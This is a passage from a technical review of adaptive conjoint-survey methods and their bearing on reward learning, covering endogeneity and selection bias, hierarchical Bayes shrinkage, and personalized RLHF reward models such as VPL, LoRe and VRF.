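Hauser and Toubia could not prove the result for larger surveys, but they explain it by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, where the company that wins an oil field of unknown value is usually the one that overestimated it most. ACA similarly searches a large pool of possible pairs and picks one with a very small predicted difference in appeal. Some predicted differences are small because the products really are close, and others because of errors in earlier answers. The respondent's answer therefore tends to show a bigger difference than ACA predicted, and ACA raises its estimates for the preferred product's features.

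The part-worths of minor features rise the most in proportion to their size. A balanced pair often sets two minor features against one major one, so minor features tend to be on the side with more features. The corrections raise the total of the part-worths over the interview, and the part-worths of features on that side are more likely to rise.

In Hauser and Toubia's simulation of 1,000 ACA respondents, everyone had the same part-worths, which ran from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. The average estimate was 18% too high for the smallest part-worth and about 12% too high for the largest. Price was one of the minor attributes, so its weight was 18% too high, while most other weights were about 11% too high. Because these percentages differed, the errors did not fully cancel when part-worths were converted into money, and the survey understated what respondents would pay by 5.6% on average. The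 best-liked feature was worth $150 to respondents but the estimate was $142, so a firm that could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

Four further simulations tested whether the winner's curse was really the cause.

1. Hauser and Toubia removed utility balance from ACA's selection rule. Part-worths averaged about 50 in this simulation, and the average bias fell from 4.2 to 0.1.
2. They restored utility balance but allowed only pairs with the same number of features on each side. A surprising answer then moves value between features without raising the total, and the bias disappeared.
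3. They varied the length of the survey. If the explanation is right, the bias should grow at first and vanish if respondents answer all 1,470 possible questions. It grew for about 20 questions, then levelled off and declined slightly up to the fortieth.
4. They kept the questions that ACA had selected but drew new response errors for the answers. The bias became insignificant.

The fourth test is the most direct because it kept the pairs exactly as balanced as before and removed only the link between the questions and the errors.

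Hauser and Toubia estimate the bias at 12% to 18% when response errors are as large as those in a real survey. They consider this modest because the response error was about 21% of total utility, and they expect the bias to change only decisions that are very sensitive to the estimates. But utility balance also makes metric questions less efficient, so accepting the bias brings no benefit.

### When people differ

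Adaptive questions can distort averages even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose people value the sleeve and the pocket at anywhere from 0 to 6 points each, with all values equally likely, so each feature averages 3. The software again asks how much the two features differ in value, then how much the less valuable one is worth. Someone who values the sleeve at 5 and the pocket at 1 answers 4 and then 1, which reveals both values exactly. Averaging these individual estimates across people gives the correct average of 3 for each feature.

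A researcher who instead pools everyone's answers in a single regression gets an estimate of 2 for each. Only people who value the sleeve less than the pocket answer a direct question about the sleeve, and their answers average 2. Hauser and Toubia call this *selection bias*, and it grows as tastes become more varied.

They separated the two biases by simulating people with varied tastes, then reusing ACA's questions with new response errors, new people or both. The true part-worths averaged 54.6.

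| Answers to ACA's questions | Bias in averaged individual estimates | Bias in pooled regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +6.3 | −22.4 |
| New errors, same people | −0.5 | −22.8 |
| Same errors, new people | +6.9 | +1.0 |
| New errors, new people | +0.1 | +0.6 |

Endogeneity bias and selection bias work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel, because the first depends on errors in people's answers and the second on how much people differ. If people disagree about colour but agree about handles, for example, the pooled estimate for colour will be too low by a larger amount than the estimate for handles.

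In the real laptop-bag survey, the two calculations gave opposite results. The researchers had randomly assigned 88 people to fixed questions and 80 to ACA's, with 16 questions each. In averages of the individual estimates, the part-worths from ACA were 42% larger than those from the fixed questions. A handle was worth $27.91 with ACA and $15.54 with fixed questions, so a $20 handle would look worthwhile only with ACA. When Hauser and Toubia pooled the answers instead, the part-worths from ACA were 53% smaller.

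These results fit the theory only loosely. The 42% gap is far more than the 12% to 18% that endogeneity bias should produce, and three of the ten part-worths were smaller with ACA. The two groups may also have had somewhat different tastes, and ACA's answers contained more response error. In 1991, Paul Green, Abba Krieger and Manoj Agarwal suggested that people spread their ratings across the whole scale even when all the pairs are close, which would inflate the part-worths without any endogeneity.

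All this evidence concerns metric questions. Hauser and Toubia also simulated 200 people answering polyhedral choice questions, and found no significant difference in bias from a fixed questionnaire, whatever the size of the part-worth. But one simulation of one adaptive method can't rule out bias for choice questions in general, particularly for methods that seek out near-ties. Surveys that use a pretest to design one questionnaire for everybody avoid endogeneity bias, because the questions depend on errors in other people's answers.

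### The likelihood-principle defence

Liu, Otter and Allenby replied in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* (2007). Sawtooth Software, which makes ACA, published their shorter version in its conference proceedings (2008). Their argument has four premises.

1. Everything the data can reveal about the part-worths is in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the data for each possible set of part-worths. This is the *likelihood principle*, which Liu and colleagues trace to the statistician R. A. Fisher.
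2. Once a survey is over, the analyst should reason from the answers that people actually gave. Bias is an average over imaginary repetitions of the survey, so it is the wrong standard for judging an estimate from real data.
3. The record of an adaptive interview contains questions as well as answers. Its likelihood is therefore the probability of each answer, given the question and the part-worths, multiplied by the probability of each question, given what came before.
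4. ACA's rule determines the next question from the earlier answers. For an analyst who knows those answers, the question has a probability of 1, whatever the part-worths.

Multiplying by 1 leaves the likelihood the same as if the researcher had chosen these questions in advance, so the analyst can ignore the adaptation.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the bias and demonstrate it with a simulated survey. Two features were worth 1 and 2, and each respondent rated three products. The third question was about the difference between the features if the first two answers had the same sign, and about their sum otherwise, which mimics utility balance. Over 1,000 repetitions with 1,000 respondents each, the individual least-squares estimates averaged 1.20 and 2.41, about 20% too high. These estimates used every answer, so including all the data does not make least squares unbiased.

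The second premise is the controversial one. For a single respondent, accepting it changes the interpretation of the estimate more than its value. If errors are normally distributed and the analyst has no prior information about tastes, the Bayesian estimate is the same as the least-squares estimate. Hauser and Toubia would average over the answers that a person with known part-worths might give, whereas a Bayesian averages over the people who might have given the answers received. If the analyst has the right distribution of tastes, the estimate equals the average true part-worth of everyone who would give those answers, regardless of how the software selected the questions.

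Following the likelihood principle also changes the estimates for a whole sample of people. In the first example, where everyone's part-worths were 2 and 1, averaging the individual estimates gave 3 and 2, but a single regression on everyone's answers gives exactly 2 and 1. In the example with varied tastes and no mistakes, averaging gave the right answer and the single regression did not. Averaging never uses one person's answers to correct errors in another's, and the single regression assumes that everyone has the same tastes. A model that allows for both varied tastes and mistakes, such as hierarchical Bayes, can avoid both problems.

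The defence applies to analysing a survey, so it gives researchers no reason to prefer ACA's questions when planning one. Before collecting data, it is sensible to compare average performance over possible datasets, and Liu and colleagues agree that Bayesians do so. They suggest that utility balance may still be worthwhile if it makes people answer more thoughtfully. But the extra response error in ACA's answers counts against this.

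### Keeping the answers that drove the selection

The fourth premise fails if the analyst discards answers that influenced the questions. ACA first asks respondents how important each feature is, and uses these ratings to select its first pairs. In their illustration with 1,000 respondents, Hauser and Toubia used the ratings for selection but left them out of the estimation. They also reported that hierarchical Bayes gave averages that were too low in a similar simulation. Leaving out the ratings may be the reason, since it makes the likelihood wrong.

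Danaf, Guevara and colleagues extended the defence to choice questions and tested it in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* (2020). They simulated 10,000 people who each saw 16 menus of transport subscriptions. Each menu had three plans and the option of buying none. The first two menus were random. For each later menu, the software estimated the person's tastes from their earlier choices and offered the three plans, out of ten, that it predicted they would like best.

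Danaf and colleagues then estimated the average value of access to public transport, both with and without the choices from the first two menus. The true average was 1.00.

| Choices used per person | Starting from the first menu | Starting from the third menu |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.04 |

The estimate from the third menu alone was 1.91. People who chose public transport on the random menus were more likely to be offered it again, so those who saw it on the third menu liked it more than average. An analyst who doesn't know this will overestimate its appeal to the whole population. The error shrinks as the analysis includes more menus, because most of the choices that shaped the later menus are then in the data. By the sixteenth menu, the estimate for public transport was accurate even without the first two menus, but the estimated appeal of buying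 any plan was still too high.

The selection rule can also be random, as long as its probabilities depend only on earlier questions and answers. Danaf and colleagues think completeness explains why earlier studies of adaptive transport surveys disagreed about whether the estimates were biased. Researchers can easily lose completeness by accident. They might use a short screening survey to decide which options to show and then analyse only the main survey. Or they might run an adaptive survey that alternates between urban and suburban trips and then fit a separate model to each type of trip.

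### When the model is wrong

The likelihood principle also assumes that the likelihood is correct. If it isn't, the estimates depend on which questions people answered, even with a complete record.

Suppose the value of padding in a laptop bag rises with the square of its thickness, from 0 with no padding to 1 at one centimetre, but the analyst assumes a straight line starting at zero. Ratings of the thickest padding are the most informative about a straight line, so an efficient survey includes only one-centimetre padding and gives an estimated slope of 1. The line that best fits all thicknesses has a slope of 0.75. Even with unlimited ratings, the mean squared error over all thicknesses is about 2.7 times as large with a slope of 1 as with a slope of 0.75. If the analyst had assumed a squared relationship, asking only about thick padding would have done no harm.

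Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this bias in designs that maximize information gain. They found that it grows as the model gets further from the truth, and that it affects models less if they assume noisier answers. They derived these results for linear models and found the same pattern in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

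In a linear model with constant noise, the most informative questions don't depend on the answers. The bias that Sloman and colleagues found in this setting comes from asking an unrepresentative set of questions, so a fixed design with the same questions would have it too. With choice questions, estimates can be biased both by an unrepresentative set and by choosing questions from earlier answers. For example, if people answer near-ties more carelessly than the logit model assumes, a method that concentrates on near-ties will collect much of its data where the model is least accurate.

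*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) offers a machine-learning correction for unrepresentative data, which weights each labelled example according to how likely the selection rule was to pick it. Suppose the software selects 10 examples to be labelled from a pool of 100. The first example gets a weight of 1 if the software picked it at random, 0.27 if the rule was five times as likely as chance to pick it, and 1.9 if the rule was half as likely. The correction only works if every example has some chance of selection, so a rule that always takes the top-scoring question would need to include some randomness, for example by choosing a question at random a tenth of the time.

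With these weights, the average error on the labelled examples is an unbiased estimate of the average error on the whole population. The proof assumes that the model's parameters don't depend on those labels, so it applies more directly to evaluating a model than to training one. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved the training of linear regressions but could be useless or harmful for neural networks. A large network trained on few examples tends to overfit, and the bias from active selection can partly counteract this. The weights may therefore be more useful for the linear rewards common in robotics than for the neural reward models of RLHF.

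Reusing data raises both concerns. Suppose one team asks annotators about the pairs that are hardest for its own reward model, and another team later trains a different model on the labels. If the second team has every label that influenced the selection, and its model is correct, the likelihood argument still holds. If its model is wrong, it will fit best on pairs that were hard for the first team's model, which may be a poor sample of the answers it will have to score. A team that receives only the last few batches of labels faces the same problem as Danaf and colleagues without their first two menus, at least if the first team tailored the pairs to individual annotators.

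### Asking the same questions again

Zhao and Jun's design algorithm collects labels in rounds and guards against endogeneity bias. In each round, it estimates the weights using only that round's labels. At the end, annotators relabel all the pairs from the main rounds, and the algorithm fits the final reward to the new labels alone. Errors in the old labels still affected which pairs were chosen, but they are not in the data used for the final fit. Hauser and Toubia's fourth test used the same procedure, with simulated errors in place of real annotators.

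Zhao and Jun added this step because the formula for their margins of error is valid only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used in the estimate. They did not measure a bias. The step doubles the number of labels from the main rounds and then leaves the first set out of the estimate. From a Bayesian point of view, leaving out the old labels is wasteful because they contain as much information as the new ones.

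Discarding the old labels is safe in Zhao and Jun's setting because they assume that all annotators share the same weights. If annotators differ and each gets questions tailored to them, new labels from the same people won't remove selection bias. In Hauser and Toubia's simulation, drawing new response errors eliminated the endogeneity bias but left the pooled estimates 42% too low. An RLHF project can avoid this selection bias by choosing pairs for the whole group and assigning them to annotators at random.

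Zhao and Jun's greedy rule has no final phase, and it should be prone to the winner's curse because it favours pairs with small estimated gaps. If early errors make a pair's gap look too large, the rule selects that pair less often, so the error can persist. If they make the gap look too small, the rule keeps selecting the pair and the new answers correct the estimate. The estimated gaps should therefore be too large on average, like the part-worths in ACA, though the bias should be smaller when different pairs depend on the same weights.

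Zhao and Jun's accuracy tests would not reveal such a bias, because making every gap 20% too large doesn't change which answer scores higher. The bias could still affect RLHF, where training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Inflated rewards would make that penalty relatively weaker.

Other common measures in reward learning, such as the largest prediction error, combine bias with random error. Researchers could easily add a direct test for bias to any simulation with known weights. They would keep the questions that the algorithm selected, draw new answers to them, and check whether the average estimate changes.

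Some reward-learning methods need the test less. Mukherjee and colleagues choose all their questions before anyone answers, as do Scheid and colleagues, so endogeneity bias can't arise. The robots of Bıyık and colleagues adapt their questions, but they update a probability distribution over one person's weights with every answer. The likelihood-principle defence therefore applies to them if the logit model and the starting distribution are right.

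## How much should one person's estimate borrow from other people's answers?

Most conjoint respondents answer too few questions to determine their own part-worths. Chapelle and Harchaoui (2004), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Conjoint Analysis*, used 11 industrial surveys in which each person answered 6 to 15 questions. The products had 13 to 28 attribute levels in total. Only differences between the levels of an attribute affect choices, which still leaves roughly 10 to 22 part-worths to estimate for each person.

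Pooling everyone's answers to estimate one set of part-worths gives a precise estimate of an average buyer, who may not resemble any real buyer. (If software has adapted metric questions to each person, pooling also causes the selection bias described earlier.) Estimating each person's part-worths separately avoids this, but least squares has no unique solution when there are more part-worths than ratings. With choice questions, separate estimates can be infinite. If a respondent takes the padded sleeve every time it is the only difference between two bags, the likelihood keeps rising as the sleeve's part-worth rises.

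According to Sawtooth Software, analysts in the 1970s and 1980s usually pooled choice data, although many knew that this hid important differences between people. Methods that could estimate individual part-worths from a reasonable number of choice questions arrived in the 1990s. The most influential, hierarchical Bayes, is a form of *partial pooling*, which combines a person's own answers with what other people's answers suggest about that person.

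### How hierarchical Bayes works

The model has two levels. At the upper level, each person's weights come from a normal distribution that describes the population:

wᵢ ~ N(α, Σ)

The vector α holds the average weights. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much people differ on each attribute and which tastes tend to go together. At the lower level, person i's answers follow the logit choice model with weights wᵢ. The software estimates α, Σ and everyone's weights together, usually by Gibbs sampling. It draws a plausible value for each of the three in turn, given the current values of the other two. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the draws.

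With a single part-worth, the calculation is simple. Let τ² be the variance between people, and s² the sampling variance of the estimate from one person's own answers. If the errors are normal, the combined estimate is

population mean + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (own estimate − population mean)

Suppose the population mean and τ² are both 1, and a respondent's own answers give an estimate of 3. The combined estimate is 2 if s² is 1, and 1.4 if s² is 4. This pull towards the population mean is called *shrinkage*. The last three columns of the table show the average squared error across people from this population.

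| Sampling variance | Combined estimate | Error, separate | Error, pooled | Error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Full pooling assumes τ² is zero, and separate estimation is the limit as τ² becomes very large. The analyst can estimate τ² from the data. If people's separate estimates have a variance of 5 and sampling error accounts for 4 of that, differences in taste account for the remaining 1.

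Shrinkage improves accuracy on average, but not for everyone. A respondent whose part-worth really is 3, and whose answers are as noisy as in the last row, will get an estimate of 1.4 on average. The method treats most of the respondent's apparent difference from other people as error, which is right for most people whose own answers give an estimate of 3, but this respondent really does differ that much.

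The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the population. Suppose half of the respondents have part-worths centered on 2 and the other half on −2, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. One respondent's own answers give an estimate of 2 with a sampling variance of 4. A model with a single normal distribution puts the peak at zero, where there is almost nobody, and shrinks the estimate to about 1. A model with two groups gives about 1.5, because this person probably belongs to the first group. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen et al., 2017) presents a machine-learning method for populations with several peaks and continuous variation around each.

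### Shorter questionnaires and faster estimates

In *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (1996), Peter Lenk and colleagues tested how few answers per person hierarchical Bayes needs. They started with complete sets of ratings and randomly deleted some of each person's answers. The method could still estimate individual part-worths and the differences between people when too few answers remained to fit least squares to each person separately.

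Lenk and colleagues also analysed whether to ask more people or more questions. When tastes vary a lot compared with response error, and everyone rates the same products, the best use of a fixed budget is to ask more people fewer questions each. In a simplified example, τ² is 1, each rating of a feature has an error variance of 4, and a firm can afford 1,200 ratings. Four ratings from each of 300 people give the estimated population mean a variance of (1 + 4/4)/300, or about 0.007, while twelve ratings from each of 100 people give about 0.013. But the longer questionnaire halves the squared error in each person's own estimate, from 0.5 to 0.25, so the better choice depends on whether the firm wants to estimate the population's average tastes or each individual's. The comparison ignores the cost of recruiting people.

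The main complaint about hierarchical Bayes was its computing time. Chapelle and Harchaoui replaced the sampling with an optimization that minimizes

Σᵢ [ −log P(answers of person i | wᵢ) + ‖wᵢ − α‖² ]

The first term measures how badly the weights explain a person's answers, and the second penalizes distance from the population average. The method cut the average time from 19 minutes to 1.8 seconds. In simulations with 100 people who each answered only four questions, its errors in individual part-worths were slightly smaller than those from sampling in all four conditions.

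On the 11 real surveys, the fast version predicted choices better than sampling in five, worse in five and equally well in one. In its worst result, its error rate was 40%, compared with 25% for sampling. Chapelle and Harchaoui acknowledge that their approximation amounts to fixing Σ as the identity matrix, which assumes that every part-worth varies equally between people. That may explain the bad result, since software with a fixed Σ can't learn that people agree about one attribute and disagree about another.

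They also tried a support vector machine, a classifier that separates chosen from rejected products by as wide a margin as possible. To estimate one person's part-worths, it uses everyone's answers but penalizes errors on that person's own answers more heavily. If the penalties are equal, everyone gets the same part-worths, and as the penalty on other people's answers becomes tiny, each person's estimate comes to depend almost entirely on their own answers. This method was about as accurate as hierarchical Bayes in the simulations but less reliable on the real surveys.

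Ridge regression, a related method that Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser present as a remedy for unstable individual estimates, shrinks part-worths towards zero by penalizing large ones. *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* (Theodoros Evgeniou, Massimiliano Pontil and Olivier Toubia, 2007) instead penalizes distance from the population mean. In hierarchical Bayes, the amount of shrinkage depends partly on a prior distribution for Σ that the analyst has to choose. The 2007 loss function has no such setting, so the two methods shrink by different amounts.

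### Choosing a new person's first questions

The population distribution is also useful before a new respondent has answered anything. If earlier respondents disagreed widely about the value of the sleeve but not about the phone pocket, the first question for a new person should be about the sleeve. If people who want a sleeve usually want a waterproof cover too, the answer is also evidence about the cover.

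Jie Yu, Peter Goos and Martina Vandebroek built a sequential design on this idea in *Individually adapted sequential Bayesian conjoint-choice designs in the presence of consumer heterogeneity* (2011). In their simulations, it estimated individual part-worths and predicted choices better than three non-adaptive designs in every condition. The improvement was greatest when tastes varied widely. The method also did well when people answered inconsistently, where the original polyhedral method was weak.

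In *Sequential choice designs to estimate the distribution of willingness-to-pay*, Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek applied the same method to 250 simulated people. Each person answered 16 three-option questions, and the model had six weights per person.

1. The software uses the population distribution to design five opening questions for each person.
2. It combines that distribution with the person's five answers to get an updated distribution for that person's weights.
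3. It picks the next question that should make the weights most precise, averaged over the updated distribution.
4. It updates again after each answer until the person has answered 11 more questions.
5. It then analyses everyone's answers together with hierarchical Bayes.

The adaptive design had an average error of 1.02 in individual weights, compared with 1.25 for a nearly orthogonal design and 1.22 for a fixed design based on the same population distribution. Using the distribution to write one questionnaire for everybody reduced the error by only about 2%. Most of the benefit came from using the distribution as a starting point and then adapting to each person.

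The software's population distribution was exactly right in this test. In further tests, Danthurebandara and colleagues made its averages wrong by 0.3 or 0.6 and found that the sequential design still recovered the spread of willingness to pay better than the fixed designs in most cases. They kept the variances correct, so they did not test what happens when the software underestimates how much people differ. That error would probably do more harm than wrong averages, because the software would give too much weight to the population average and choose unsuitable questions for unusual people.

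Toubia and colleagues also found in simulations that an informative starting distribution helped their probabilistic polyhedral method. Crabbe and Vandebroek, in *Improving the efficiency of individualized designs for the mixed logit choice model*, added personal characteristics, so that a student and a retired person can start with different expected part-worths. *Serial Choice Conjoint Analysis for Estimating Discrete Choice Models* (2010) instead updates the design between respondents, which limits endogeneity bias.

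### What a single reward model loses

A standard RLHF reward model pools all annotators' answers completely. Suppose 70% of annotators have a reward weight of 2 on the amount of detail in an answer, and the other 30% have a weight of −2. When two answers differ by one unit of detail, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second pick the more detailed one. That is 65% of all annotators, so the pooled model estimates a weight of 0.63, which matches neither group. Training then pushes the language model towards more detail for everyone, including the 30% who want less.

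The pooled data look the same as data from annotators who all mildly prefer detail and answer inconsistently. Repeated answers from the same person distinguish the two cases. If everyone has a weight of 0.63, someone who picked the detailed answer once has a 65% chance of picking it again in the next such pair. If there are two groups with different preferences, the chance is 84%. A company that doesn't record which annotator gave which label can't make this comparison.

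Pooling does less harm when people mostly agree. If everyone wants correct answers and differs only in how much they care, one model will usually rank a correct answer above a wrong one for all of them. A personalized model improves the ranking only for pairs of answers that people would rank differently.

### Inferring a hidden user variable

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, gave each user a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. Their method, VPL, trains two neural networks together. An encoder reads a few comparisons labelled by one user and outputs a normal distribution over z. The reward model then scores answers for a value of z drawn from that distribution. Training maximizes

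average log P(user's choices | z) − KL(user's distribution ‖ prior)

The KL term measures how far a user's distribution is from a prior that all users share. It penalizes estimates that differ from the prior without explaining the user's choices better, so estimates shrink toward the prior.

VPL is essentially hierarchical Bayes with neural networks. Both have a population distribution, hidden values for each person and the logit choice model. The main difference in estimation is that VPL's encoder is trained to estimate a user's distribution in one step, without running a sampler for each new user. None of the VPL paper's 74 references is to marketing research.

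For language models, VPL needs a new user to answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey set. Poddar and colleagues used UltraFeedback's scores to create two artificial users, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest one. With GPT-2, VPL predicted 74.8% of their choices and the pooled model 49.8%. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

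In the test with two users, the researchers had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, so the pooled model could hardly have done better. The 25-point gain therefore measures how well VPL can tell two opposed types of user apart, but it is weak evidence of how much personalization would improve an ordinary reward model. VPL was fairly robust to mistakes and still beat the pooled model when a quarter of the new user's answers were reversed.

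Poddar and colleagues also tested VPL on simulated robots. In one task, a robot tidied a kitchen for users who sorted objects either by function or by material. In another, an agent had to reach a user's preferred place in a maze, but the pooled reward averaged the users' goals and sent it to the wrong place. When the software picked the questions expected to reveal most about z, the agent performed as well with half as many questions. Yu and colleagues had also used a population distribution to choose each person's questions, but VPL selects a whole set at once instead of updating after each answer.

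Personalization also makes the problem of scale worse. VPL's rewards were much larger for some values of z than for others, which disrupted the robots' training. The researchers replaced each reward with the average probability that the option would beat the others in the data, so every reward lay between 0 and 1.

VPL can also end up with full pooling. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that when users give few answers and the reward model is very flexible, the networks may ignore z and fit a single reward for everyone, even though tastes differ. Heavy shrinkage in hierarchical Bayes is less drastic, and in the earlier example with a sampling variance of 4 it still kept a fifth of the person's difference from the mean. To keep VPL from ignoring z, Kim and Kim add fictitious annotators who give the opposite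 answer to every question, and train the encoder to give them mirror-image values of z.

### Mixing shared rewards

The other main approach learns a few basis rewards that all users share and gives each user a personal mixture of them. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapted this from collaborative ranking, which uses a few of a person's comparisons, together with other people's, to predict how that person would rank many items. Chapelle and Harchaoui had already noted in 2004 that conjoint analysis resembles collaborative filtering, which uses ratings instead of comparisons. But they pointed out that users of a recommendation system rate many of the same items, while conjoint respondents usually see different questions.

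LoRe can start from an existing reward model, which converts each answer into a long list of features. It learns a matrix that turns those features into, say, eight basis rewards, which might capture qualities such as brevity or formality. At the same time, it fits each user's weights on the eight rewards, with the weights constrained to be non-negative and add up to 1. For a new user, it keeps the basis rewards fixed and fits only the weights. That leaves seven unknowns instead of one for each feature, so a handful of comparisons can be enough.

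In conjoint terms, LoRe assumes that people differ in only a few directions. A hierarchical Bayes model would make the same assumption if its covariance matrix had low rank. But LoRe has no population distribution for the users' weights. It learns the basis rewards from other people's answers, but not which weights are common, and it fits each new user's weights by maximum likelihood.

That makes a big difference when a user has given few answers. Suppose one basis reward favours detail and another favours brevity. In a pair of responses, the more detailed one scores 1 higher on the first reward and 1 lower on the second. If a new user picks the detailed response in their first answer, maximum likelihood puts a weight of 1 on detail and 0 on brevity. If the software instead started with all mixtures equally likely, its average estimate of the weight on detail would rise from 0.5 to only 0.58.

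PReF, which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2025, also gives each user a mixture of shared rewards. It needs about ten answers from a new user, and human judges preferred its responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67% of the time. Human judgments are a better test of usefulness than predicting artificial users' choices, but this test compared a complete personalized system with a default chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the mixture of shared rewards contributed.

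*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on LoRe by separating what users have in common from what they disagree about. Hierarchical Bayes similarly separates the average weights α and each person's deviation from them.

### Adding a population distribution

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) criticizes LoRe and PReF for fitting each user's weights in isolation and ignoring the uncertainty in them. Its method, VRF, adds a population distribution. An encoder converts each of the user's answers into a normal distribution over possible tastes. VRF averages these, giving more weight to the more precise ones, as the shrinkage formula does. It then compares the result with several distributions learned from all users, one for each basis reward,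 and gives the closest ones the most weight. During training, a penalty keeps users near the mixture of these distributions. VRF is therefore close to a hierarchical Bayes model whose population has several groups.

Lee and colleagues compared VRF with a pooled model, VPL, LoRe and PAL. PAL represents each user's ideal answer as a blend of shared prototypes and scores other answers by how close they are to it. The table gives the percentage of preferences each method predicted correctly, averaging the results for users in the training data and for new users. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, and in this comparison they have very diverse tastes. TL;DR contains real people's preferences between summaries, and PRISM contains real people's preferences between chatbot answers.

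| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

VPL did worse than the pooled model on all three datasets, and LoRe beat it only on TL;DR, by less than a point. Even VRF's lead on PRISM was just 1.7 points. PRISM users averaged fewer than six conversations each, so there was little evidence about any one person. They may also have agreed about most answers, unlike the artificial users in the VPL experiments.

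With too little data about a person, a pooled reward model can be a better choice than a separate estimate, even if people's tastes differ. On PersonalLLM, PReF correctly predicted 94.4% of preferences for users in the training data, about 4 points more than the pooled model, but only 81.1% for new users, about 9 points less.

The shape of the population distribution mattered for VRF too. When Lee and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single standard normal distribution, accuracy on PersonalLLM fell from 95.3% to 91.7%. Accuracy was 93.3% without the penalty, so using a badly chosen population distribution was worse than using none. Conjoint analysts face the same risk when they fit one normal distribution to a market with distinct segments.

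VRF's probabilities also improved more than its accuracy. On PRISM, the average difference between the predicted probability and the actual frequency fell from 8.4 percentage points with the pooled model to 2.7 with VRF. One reason is that VRF makes less confident predictions when the basis rewards conflict. Suppose a user puts equal weight on two basis rewards, and one answer in a pair scores 3 higher on the first but 1 lower on the second. The average gap is 1, which would normally give a probability of 73%. The two gaps have a variance of 4, so VRF divides the average by √(1 + 4π/8), or about 1.6, and predicts 65%.

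New users may not always need to compare answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026) tested a ranking model that uses no labelled comparisons from the user. On three recommendation datasets, its results were within the noise of those from VPL, the best factorized method tested. The test measured how much the selected text overlapped with a reference text, not whether users liked it.

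### Annotators who differ in reliability

People can share the same tastes but differ in how well they judge. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Pangpang Liu, Chengchun Shi and Will Wei Sun modeled annotators as having the same reward weights but different rationality coefficients β. Their algorithm uses D-efficiency to choose both the next pair of answers and the annotator who labels it.

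Under this model, an annotator's answer provides information β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p now depends on β times the utility gap. When two options have equal utilities, an annotator with a β of 1 provides four times as much information as one with a β of 0.5. But if the utility gap is 4, the less consistent annotator's answer is about 50% more informative, because the more consistent one would almost certainly pick the better option. So the most consistent annotators should label the pairs with similar utilities, and less consistent ones can label some of the pairs with large gaps.

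Conjoint researchers had modelled differences in reliability much earlier. In 1996, Lenk and colleagues gave each respondent a separate error variance as well as separate part-worths. Liu, Shi and Sun's algorithm lets only reliability vary, unlike hierarchical Bayes and the personalized reward models, which let tastes vary. If 30% of annotators consistently want shorter answers than the rest, a model that assumes everyone has the same tastes will treat them as unreliable and give their labels little weight.

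## Do selected questions beat fixed or random ones in practice?

Adaptive conjoint questions have beaten fixed ones mainly in short surveys of people who answer consistently and differ in their tastes. In reward learning, some selection rules clearly beat random pairs and others do worse. The studies are hard to compare because they use different baselines, measure different outcomes, and differ in who or what answers the questions.

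### Laptop bags and digital cameras

Toubia, Simester and colleagues checked their laptop-bag predictions against real choices. The 330 respondents each answered polyhedral questions, a fixed efficient questionnaire or ACA's questions, all in metric form. Each then had $100 to spend on one of five bags and could keep the change. Overall, polyhedral questions gave the best predictions of both further survey answers and the bags people chose.

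In this study's simulations, polyhedral questions were best or tied for best whenever the questionnaire was short. With more questions, fixed efficient designs did better in some conditions. A fixed design only has its good statistical properties once the respondent finishes it, whereas an adaptive survey starts with whatever is most uncertain.

In Toubia and colleagues' simulations with choice questions, polyhedral selection lost its lead over fixed designs when respondents made many mistakes. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou, Toubia and colleagues (2008) traced this weakness to the fact that one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true part-worths. In one of the 2008 simulations, the polyhedral estimates stopped improving after a few questions.

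Their alternative penalizes disagreement with an answer instead of ruling anything out. Let z be the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected product. After n answers, the software does the following.

1. It finds the weights w that minimize Σ(1 − z·w)² + ‖w‖²/n. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the answers, and the second keeps the weights small.
2. It looks for the direction in which this loss is flattest, meaning that the answers so far say least about it. It considers only contrasts between products with equal estimated utility.
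3. It builds real products whose contrast is as close as possible to that direction.

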